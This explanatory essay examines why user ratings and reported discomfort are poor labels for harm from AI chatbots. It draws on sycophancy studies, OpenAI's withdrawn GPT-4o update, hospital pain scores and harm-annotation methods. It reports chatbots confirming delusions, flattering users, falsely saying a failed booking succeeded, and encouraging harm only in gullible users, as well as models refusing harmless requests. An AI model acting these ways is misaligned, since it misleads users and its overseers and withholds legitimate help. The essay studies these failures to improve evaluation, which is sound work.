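In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. A chatbot can disempower someone by leading them to a false belief, replacing their sense of right and wrong with its own, or taking over an action, such as writing to an ex-partner, in a way that doesn't fit their values.

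A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment "potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each one from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, and agreeing that the government is plotting against the user as severe.

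Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. At the rate for false beliefs, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one or more of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

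In some of the worst conversations, Claude told people who thought they were being stalked that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In others, it called a user's partner a narcissist after hearing one side of the story, or wrote a user's romantic messages in full and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for these responses, and few objected.

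To find out whether users disliked conversations with the potential to disempower them, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment and in every subject area.

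This doesn't yet show that people fail to notice harm, because a reply with the potential to harm someone may not actually do so. In a related test with invented conversations, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten asks the AI to "just decide for me". Under the researchers' grading, a reply that told the user to stop and eat was disempowering, but one that gave much the same advice and then asked what sounded doable was not. Many people would prefer the first reply and come to no harm from it. The test also used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Across 360 such conversations, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

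### Believers and regretters

The more telling comparison is between two groups of users who showed signs of having acted on what Claude told them. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other falsehoods. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. They lost money and friends, and some put themselves in legal danger, but most kept their false beliefs. In the other group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached, often to a partner, an ex or a relative. Many regretted it at once, and one said, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

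| Rated conversations | What marked them out | Thumbs-up rate, against 79.8% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | The kind of exchange | Higher |
| User adopted a false belief | Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", or acting on the belief | Higher |
| User took an action that didn't fit their values | Often an expression of regret | Substantially lower |
| User made a judgment that didn't fit their values | Often an expression of regret | Substantially lower |

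A developer who used these ratings as harm labels would catch many of the regretted messages but record the false beliefs as successes. This contrast comes partly from how the categories were defined. The classifier found harmful actions largely by looking for regret, and people who say they regret a conversation tend to give it a thumbs-down. It would not have counted someone who sent an equally damaging message but blamed the recipient. Similarly, a user who says "you've opened my eyes" is already praising the conversation. The table therefore shows that people who notice a harm rate the conversation badly, which is reassuring but not surprising. It doesn't show what share of harmed people notice.

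The last row is the weakest. When the researchers developed their test for distorted value judgments that had taken effect, they couldn't find a clear example to check it against, and the test found none in the main sample of 1.5 million conversations.

The other ratings also depend on an AI model's judgment. When a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to show broad patterns, but the researchers had only a handful of examples for checking the tests for beliefs and actions. Claude was rating conversations with Claude, so it might have accepted the same plausible-sounding false beliefs as the version it was rating.

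Users also chose whether to rate a conversation. Someone whose belief in a cosmic mission has just been confirmed may be more likely to leave a rating than someone who got slightly bad advice about a cover letter. The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but one possible reason is that Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer of the ratings were complaints about broken code.

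Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest answer. That takes an experiment.

### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat that person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

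After eight rounds of conversation, people who used the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who used the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. Yet they trusted their chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Some called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as people who used the disapproving version did.

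Participants evidently didn't recognise the flattery, but it is less certain that it harmed them. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes taken from an internet forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the flattery at least contradicted a consensus. No one had judged the conflicts that people brought from their own lives. Some of those people had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot told them they hadn't. If they then felt they should apologise, it had misled them. Both chatbots' verdicts were fixed before participants described their conflicts, and neither group seems to have noticed.

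A neutral chatbot is a fairer comparison than a disapproving one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built one by having a second AI step remove validating language from its replies. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led people to blame the other person in a conflict no more than a conversation with the neutral one did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproval in one group rather than the flattery in the other, although the questions differed between the two experiments.

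Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study, with 1,364 American adults. Every other day for three weeks, three groups talked with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, while a fourth group had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do damage.

The sycophantic chatbot scored best of the three on the usual measures of user approval. People felt more understood by it, found it more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow its advice. But by the end they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. The statistical analysis suggests that they were less satisfied because they were comparing friends and family with the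 chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot may have learned to expect more from their friends than friends can always offer.

The drop is small, and satisfaction with other people was an exploratory measure that the researchers tested alongside many others, so the result needs replicating. They also found no difference between the chatbots in people's general mood. If the drop is real, though, it is a harm that no participant could have noticed, because nobody can feel their satisfaction fall by a fifth of a point over three weeks, let alone trace the fall to a chatbot they enjoy. Participants could still say how satisfied they were with their friends, and the researchers found the harm by comparing the groups' answers.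 Similarly, people in the statin trial knew how ill they felt but not what was causing it.

Many people choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

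This choice is poor evidence that people would accept harm from a chatbot's advice. They chose after three turns with each chatbot, before any advice could go wrong, and no one told them which chatbot was built to agree. They knew how each conversation felt but not what harm might follow. The choice could still be reasonable, since a person who wants company after a bad day may not care whether the advice is any good.

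### Useful things that feel bad

In the opposite case, someone gets a sound answer and objects to it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closest to testing this with a chatbot. They told one version of a model to judge claims on their merits, disagree when it should, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A baseline version had no special instructions.

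In an automated test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version still gave the right answer at the end for 81.9% of the questions, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for a version told to agree as much as possible. Then 200 people each discussed three political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of the model. Although the objective version had resisted pressure better than the baseline, people rated it lower on five-point scales for both satisfaction (an average of 3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

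They weren't necessarily wrong to do so. The four-day week is a matter of opinion, so participants had little chance to benefit from the objective version's accuracy, which the researchers had measured on other questions. People also found the objective version less respectful. It may have been curt, in which case the low ratings accurately reflected its rudeness. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

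In their second experiment, which gave people more to gain, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one version of the assistant, and revised them. Those with the objective version added the most text, about 15 words on average, but their final emails were not detectably better or worse than anyone else's. So the study shows that people like an independent-minded assistant less, but it doesn't show that the assistant helped them more.

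Research on teaching provides a clearer case because it measured both how much students learned and how much they felt they had learned. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues compared university physics students in ordinary lectures with students who worked through problems in class. The students who worked on problems learned more but felt they had learned less. A likely reason is that a fluent lecture makes a subject seem easy, while struggling with a problem shows students what they don't understand. A university that chose its teaching methods by asking students how much they had learned would tend to pick the less effective one.

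An AI tutor could face the same problem. Suppose one tutor gives the answer straight away and another asks the student to attempt the next step first. The second may well get more thumbs-down ratings from students who go on to pass the exam.

Some treatments are unpleasant by design. In exposure therapy, a therapist helps someone with a phobia face what they fear in small steps. A man who is afraid of dogs might spend half an hour in a room with a calm dog and rate his fear at 8 out of 10. That rating is accurate, and he would have felt much better if the therapist had taken the dog away. But the rating doesn't show whether the session helped or harmed him, since he might give the same rating if the therapist had carelessly let in an excitable dog. Finding out requires later evidence, such as whether he can now walk through the park.

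Reassurance can feel good even when it harms the person receiving it. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, anxious people asked the same question again and again, often about their health, even after promising to stop. Each comforting answer presumably brought brief relief. Some users recognised the habit, and one said, "I just like hearing you confirm". Refusing to reassure such a person again would probably upset them more than another comforting answer would, even if the refusal helped them more.

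### When later reports help

People notice some harms immediately, such as when a chatbot insults them or deletes their work. Bad advice takes longer to notice, and self-reports will reveal it only if the person suffers the consequence, sees it as bad, connects it to the advice, and has somewhere to say so.

Suppose 100 café owners open a second branch on a chatbot's flattering advice and all of them lose money. If half decide that the plan was unsound from the start, a fifth of those blame the chatbot, and a fifth of the owners who blame it complain, the developer gets two complaints. The other 98 owners still have either a thumbs-up or no rating on record.

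Regretted messages are relatively easy to catch because an angry reply or a block can come within an hour, while the chat with the chatbot is still open. Even so, the study could only find regret that people expressed in the same conversation. It would have missed someone who closed the window and cried, or who complained in a new chat the next day. The researchers therefore think their rates of harm that had taken effect, 0.018% for actions and 0.048% for beliefs, are probably underestimates.

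Waiting to ask people about harm doesn't help much when the harm is a false belief that also explains away its consequences. If a man believes that his colleagues are spying on him, and a friend tells him he is wrong, he may conclude that the friend is in on it and see losing the friend as further proof. That may be why so many of the believers went on approving of conversations that had led them to lose money and relationships. They might give the same thumbs-up a year later, unless something else had changed their minds.

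People who report harm later can also blame good advice for bad luck. Suppose a chatbot helps 100 people write a sincere apology to a friend, and 30 of them never get an answer. Some of those 30 will wish they had never written. They are right that it went badly, but they can't know whether using their own wording or staying silent would have gone better. A delayed complaint is better evidence of what happened than an immediate one, but not always better evidence of what caused it.

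The three-week experiment avoided both problems. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their social lives apart from the chatbot, and used random assignment to determine the chatbot's effect, so participants didn't have to work it out themselves. The café owners could also answer questions of that kind, such as whether they still have their savings, even if they never find out that the chatbot's advice was bad.

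## What happens when reducing reported discomfort becomes the goal?

A newspaper can learn something by asking readers once a year how much its comment section upsets them. If it then pays an editor a bonus for lowering the average, the survey becomes less informative, because the editor can earn the bonus by driving away the readers who complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people make it their target. Training an AI system to reduce reported discomfort sets such a target, and the system may learn to reach it in ways no editor would think of.

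### Choosing answers by reported comfort

Suppose a chatbot could give the café owner many different answers. For each one, the developer knows how comfortable people say it makes them, $R$, but not how it affects their welfare, $W$. Measure both in standard deviations from the average answer, and assume that they are jointly normal, which implies that each follows a bell curve and that average welfare rises in a straight line with reported comfort. If their correlation is $\rho$, the expected welfare of an answer with reported comfort $r$ is

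$$E[W \mid R = r] = \rho r$$

With a correlation of 0.4 between reports and welfare, an answer that is 3 standard deviations better on reports is on average 1.2 standard deviations better on welfare (0.4 × 3). About one answer in 740 scores that well on reports. A developer who could measure welfare directly could pick an equally rare answer that was 3 standard deviations better on welfare, so choosing by reports gives on average 40% of the possible benefit. The answer chosen by reports also has about a 10% chance of being worse for people than the average answer.

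That is disappointing but still useful, and under these assumptions a higher score always means higher welfare on average. The assumptions fail when the system can change the report without changing welfare. Suppose a round of training can either improve the chatbot's advice, which raises both welfare and reported comfort by 0.5, or teach it to flatter, which raises reported comfort by 3 and leaves welfare unchanged. Training that rewards reported comfort will favour flattery. The formula predicts a welfare gain of 1.2, but the real gain is zero, and if the flattery persuades some owners to sign bad leases, welfare falls as the score rises. The developer could not have foreseen this from the correlation of 0.4, because they measured it on answers that contained little flattery.

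This is a failure of optimization, because reports were a fair guide to welfare for the chatbot's old answers but not for the new ones it learned to give in training. A failure of the label is present before any training, as when the café owner gives sound advice a thumbs-down. A developer could tell the two apart by measuring welfare independently for a sample of answers before and after training. If reports match welfare poorly from the start, the developer needs better labels. If they match well at first but poorly after training, more ratings of the old answers won't help, because those answers contain no examples of what the chatbot has learned to do.

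### The fifth vital sign

American hospitals have already made reported discomfort a target. Nurses routinely record four vital signs: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. In the 1990s the American Pain Society, worried that doctors were leaving patients in pain, promoted pain as a fifth vital sign. The health system for US military veterans adopted the idea, and in 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards requiring hospitals to have policies on assessing and treating pain. According to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, nurses had to treat pain as an objective sign, and the standards reflected a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are. Opioids are strong painkillers such as morphine, and their most dangerous side effect is slowed or stopped breathing.

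Some hospitals used the pain score to decide treatment. Vila and colleagues (2005) studied a cancer hospital before and after it adopted such a rule. Cases of opioid oversedation rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days, while patients became more satisfied with their pain treatment. In 94% of these cases, staff had noted beforehand that the patient was becoming less alert, a warning sign that would not affect treatment under a rule based only on pain scores. Oversedation was still rare, and the study had no comparison hospital, so some of the increase could be due to staff recording cases more carefully.

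The patients' scores may have been accurate. Opioids relieve pain, so a lower score could reflect a real benefit, but the rule didn't account for the danger to the patient's breathing. It also made every score of 7 a reason for more treatment, though pain can persist without any injury to treat.

It is less clear that the campaign reduced pain. Pallimed's *Pain as the "5th Vital Sign" doesn't seem to help* (2006), a physician's blog post, summarises a study by Narasimhaswamy and colleagues (2006) of one hospital that trained its staff and set new rules for recording pain. They compared patients before and after these changes and found no notable difference in how staff assessed or documented pain, or in how well they controlled it. A second study found no improvement in veterans' outpatient clinics. A more ambitious project at Mount Sinai hospital in New York improved pain assessment and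 opioid prescribing, but patients reported as much pain as before.

American Medical News (2006) reported that several studies had found hospital patients were more satisfied with their pain care after the standards were introduced, even though their pain was not assessed more fully or treated more often. The neurosurgeon James Campbell, who had strongly supported the campaign, said its backers should have known that recording pain scores "would only be a starting point".

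Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, later based hospitals' payments partly on patient satisfaction, including, until 2018, patients' ratings of their pain care. Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, interviewed 23 doctors and nurses in one Midwestern hospital group. Most thought hospitals had contributed to the epidemic, and several blamed the payment policy. One nurse described patients who kept returning to the emergency room for painkillers: "For the sake of patient satisfaction scores, we give in". The interviews are good evidence that staff felt pressure to prescribe, but not of how many prescriptions resulted.

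A surgeon's 2019 column in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons defends the Joint Commission by pointing out that opioid prescriptions had been rising for at least ten years before the 2001 standards, from 76 million in 1991 to 97 million in 1997, and that the rise did not speed up afterwards. The standards also didn't require hospitals to use drugs. They therefore did not start the increase, though the timing can't show what would have happened without them. The evidence suggests that a hospital can satisfy more patients while endangering some of them, but it doesn't support blaming pain scores for the epidemic.

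The Joint Commission later changed its approach. Its *Pain assessment and management standards for hospitals* (2017), which took effect in January 2018, calls numerical pain scales "inadequate" on their own. Hospitals must also check for side effects and track what patients can do. After major abdominal surgery, for example, a patient's first goal might be to take a breath without too much pain, and a later goal might be to walk to the bathroom.

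A self-report can work as a goal when staff also watch for what it leaves out. Diernberger, Clausen and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer pain assessment and management*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned 19 British cancer centres to usual care or a more detailed assessment. The detailed assessment began with patients' ratings of their worst pain, but it also identified the type of pain, linked it to specific treatments, and had staff check again for pain and side effects. The trial judged success largely by patients' own pain ratings. More patients got relief with the detailed assessment, and spending on opioids was £17.90 per patient, compared with £25.80 under usual care. The researchers had not planned the cost comparison in advance, and spending is only a rough guide to dose.

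### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

OpenAI believes that adding thumbs ratings, together with other changes such as new uses of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This is the company's own early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so the size of their effect is unknown.

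The checks before release made the problem worse. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and the new version did well on its standard tests. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The users' approval was poor evidence because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win approval.

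OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a release over testers' doubts even when users' ratings look good, but it did not promise to stop using the ratings.

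### Learning which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a small language model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its responses. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. Within a few rounds, the model had learned behaviour that its original safety training discouraged.

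In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. When a chatbot is honest, a happy user is a reasonable sign of a successful booking. That sign became unreliable here only because optimizing for ratings taught the chatbot to lie.

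In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The label was wrong from the start, and the model learned to exploit the error. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward bad advice, and gave those users backgrounds hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would expect to find harmful advice in about two.

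The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations before training. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

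The experiment's users were all simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad answers, so it can't show how often real people do so. But its result for the 2% suggests that a small minority may be enough. The Claude ratings showed that some real users approve of conversations that could harm them.

### How much flattery comes from people's ratings?

Newer research suggests that people's preferences are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined whether, in three datasets of human choices between chatbot responses, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did.

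| Collection | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People favoured agreement only modestly, and often when the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made an unsound moral claim, they preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, the difference was −2.3 points. Whether a dataset rewards flattery therefore depends partly on who rates the responses and what they think their job is.

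*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned from large amounts of text and examples of good answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterward. Preference training increased sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's largest rise on a test of opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

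This is strong evidence that raters aren't responsible for most of the flattery in ordinary chatbots. It applies less to OpenAI's update or the simulated users, because Yang and colleagues' models learned from fixed sets of comparisons rather than from repeated rounds of their own users' approval. But a developer who dropped thumbs ratings and changed nothing else would probably still have a sycophantic model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. That gap is much larger than raters' mild preference for agreement would suggest.

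Developers can also make models more flattering without asking users anything. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warmer increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when users stated a false belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. They also trained one model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness, and another with a judge that played those values down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often, though the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect.

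### Refusing whatever sounds upsetting

A chatbot can also avoid complaints by saying less, and one that refused every request would get no complaints about upsetting answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers would upset somebody, and a developer trains the chatbot to refuse 200 requests that contain words like "suicide" or "slur". Complaints about upsetting answers might fall from 20 to 5. Of the 200 people refused, 185 would have been happy with an answer, but a score that counts only upsetting answers leaves them out.

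Current models are far from that extreme on everyday requests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 ordinary user prompts. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so some refusals may have been correct. Anthropic reports very low rates of needless refusal for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about topics such as bias and users' wellbeing.

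Models have more trouble with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, many of them a few years old, on such prompts, and the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of them. For example, when a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not say anything discriminatory. Models that refused more of these prompts weren't safer overall, since the correlation between needless refusals and harmful answers was −0.03. The model with the most needless refusals still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the dangerous prompts.

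*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes models that refuse a harmless request because of a single word. It also finds that replacing the most "feared" word makes models refuse fewer harmful requests. These models are partly reacting to vocabulary, so they can refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. This may happen because annotators marked upsetting words as harmful, or because the model learned to use those words as a shortcut during training. Researchers could distinguish these causes by checking the original labels, but not from refusal rates. If annotators had marked harmless sentences containing "suicide" as safe and the model refused them anyway, bad labels did not cause the refusals.

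Making reduced discomfort the goal can harm people whose experiences are themselves upsetting. For *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to sort themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, many of them young Black men. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often because they classed the survivors' accounts as too graphic. Slurs and African American English also led to refusals. An analysis based on the remaining answers would leave out much of what the survivors had been through.

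### Reporting to win

People change what they report once reports have consequences. Suppose 30 opponents of the cycle lane agree to flag every comment that supports it. Dana's polite comment gets 30 flags. A vicious comment on the same page upsets 100 readers. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites a British survey in which only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. At that rate, the vicious comment gets 20 flags, so a newspaper that ranks comments by flags will remove Dana's first.

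The 30 opponents may not feel any discomfort, in which case their flags are false self-reports as well as bad labels for harm. Other flags are sincere but partisan. The same study cites evidence that people are more likely to report a statement as false if it contradicts their politics, even when it is accurate. Removing organised groups would not remove that bias.

Chatbot ratings are open to the same tactics. Williams and colleagues note that some users may deliberately reward harmful behaviour to encourage more of it. Their 2% result suggests that even a small number of these users could succeed if the model could recognise them.

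False flagging differs from the booking chatbot's lie because the people supplying the labels have learned to exploit the system, rather than the system learning to exploit them. The cycle lane's opponents had little reason to organise before the newspaper began removing comments by flag count, so a test of flags from that period could have found them quite accurate. Retraining the classifier on newer flags would make matters worse, because it would learn to treat support for the cycle lane as a sign of harm and could then hide supportive comments before anyone had flagged them.

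## How should harm labels be collected and combined?

The cycle lane's opponents succeeded because the newspaper treated every flag as the same kind of evidence. If it had asked readers a specific question, it would at least have known what the answers were supposed to measure.

### Four questions, four columns

| Question | Who can answer it | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| Did this upset you? | The reader | That reader's own discomfort |
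| Would it upset others? | Anyone, by guessing | A belief about other people |
| Does it break this rule? | Someone who has studied the rule | Whether the comment fits the rule's wording |
| What happened afterwards? | The person affected, or someone who checks | Later events, whatever caused them |

Suppose a stranger replies to Dana's comment with her home address and adds "Lovely street!" One reader in ten is upset, and three in ten annotators expect other people to be. But the reply breaks the newspaper's rule against publishing private addresses, and a week later somebody slashes Dana's tyres. On the same page, a campaigner has posted the photograph of the dead cyclist behind a warning. Eight in ten readers who open it are upset, and nine in ten annotators expect people to be, but the post breaks no rule and leads to no further harm.

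If the newspaper uses a single "harmful" column, the labels in it depend on which question the newspaper asked. A classifier trained on readers' own feelings would learn to hide the photograph and leave the address up, while one trained on labels based on the rule would learn to do the opposite. Averaging all the answers wouldn't solve this problem, because adding another question about feelings would make the photograph seem more harmful.

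With separate columns, the newspaper can check whether the comments that upset people also drive them away. It can also change a rule without asking readers again how they felt. Later events are the hardest to record because somebody has to follow up with people, and a comment may not have caused what happened to them. The person who slashed Dana's tyres, for example, may never have read the newspaper.

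### Each person's view, or a written rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of asking for labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets are neither, because their creators never decided how much personal judgment they wanted.

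To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

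People who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal view, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Those given the definition probably filled its gaps with their own opinions. A developer who gives annotators a two-line definition may therefore be collecting personal opinions without knowing it.

Detailed guidelines also make disagreement easier to interpret. If two annotators apply the same rule and reach different answers, one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. Under descriptive annotation, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, so low agreement doesn't mean the labels are bad. Detailed guidelines also give outsiders a rule they can read and object to.

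But a kappa of 0.78 doesn't show that the rule is good. If the guidelines omitted threats against disabled people, all 20 annotators could consistently leave those threats unflagged. An annotator who noticed the gap would have nowhere to record it. Good rules are also long. Röttger and colleagues mention a leaked 300-page set of guidelines for Facebook's moderators.

Descriptive labels have a different weakness, because a few annotators can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of views takes dozens or even hundreds of people per text. They cite one project that used 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts. Even when annotators answer their descriptive question, they are giving a judgment. A moderator who has read thousands of slurs can think a post is hateful and feel nothing, so the answer can't replace asking whether the post upset them.

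*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators of prescriptive datasets rarely record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing it with the label. If the newspaper later dropped its rule against swearing, it could then review only the comments that annotators had marked for swearing.

### Ten ratings, three of them "harmful"

Suppose ten readers see the comment "Only a woman could have designed this junction". Three call it harmful and seven do not.

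Under majority vote, the label is "not harmful", or 0. Voting works well for removing occasional slips. If each annotator has a 15% chance of clicking the wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that five or more of the ten do so on the same comment is about 1%. But majority voting discards the three readers' answers as if they were slips, even if the readers meant them.

The soft label is 0.3. A classifier can learn from it through cross-entropy loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. If the classifier predicts a probability $p$ that a reader will call the comment harmful, the loss is

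$$L(p) = -\left[0.3\ln p + 0.7\ln(1-p)\right]$$

If 30% of raters label an example harmful and the model is trained on that share, the cross-entropy loss is $-0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of harm. The slope of this loss is $-0.3/p + 0.7/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.3$, where the loss is lowest. With the majority label, the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches zero.

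| Predicted probability of "harmful" | Loss with the majority label (0) | Loss with the soft label (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

The majority label therefore trains the classifier to be almost certain that the comment is harmless, while the soft label heavily penalises that certainty. Even the best prediction has a loss of 0.61, because no single number can match both the three readers' ratings and the other seven. Training on the ten ratings one at a time has the same effect as using the soft label, since their average loss equals $L(p)$.

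The 0.3 is uncertain. If these ten readers were a random sample, the share of all readers who would call the comment harmful could plausibly be from 11% to 60%. A soft label also counts a careless click as a dissenting opinion. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, add that a developer making a decision needs to know who disagrees and why, which the proportion alone doesn't show.

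### Choosing a jury

Their alternative is to let the developer specify whose judgments should count, and in what proportion. Suppose the ten readers were four women and six men, and all three "harmful" ratings came from women. If three-quarters of women and no men object, a jury of six women and six men would cast 4.5 of its 12 votes for "harmful" on average, or 38%, and would usually let the comment stand. A jury of nine women and three men would cast 6.75, or 56%, and would usually find it harmful. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the developer's choice of jury.

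Four women can't represent women in general, so jury learning also uses predicted ratings from people who never saw the comment. A model first predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate any text, using the text, that person's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to. A program then randomly selects annotators who fit the jury's specified makeup, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this many times and takes the median result. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, to show the developer how much the choice of jurors mattered.

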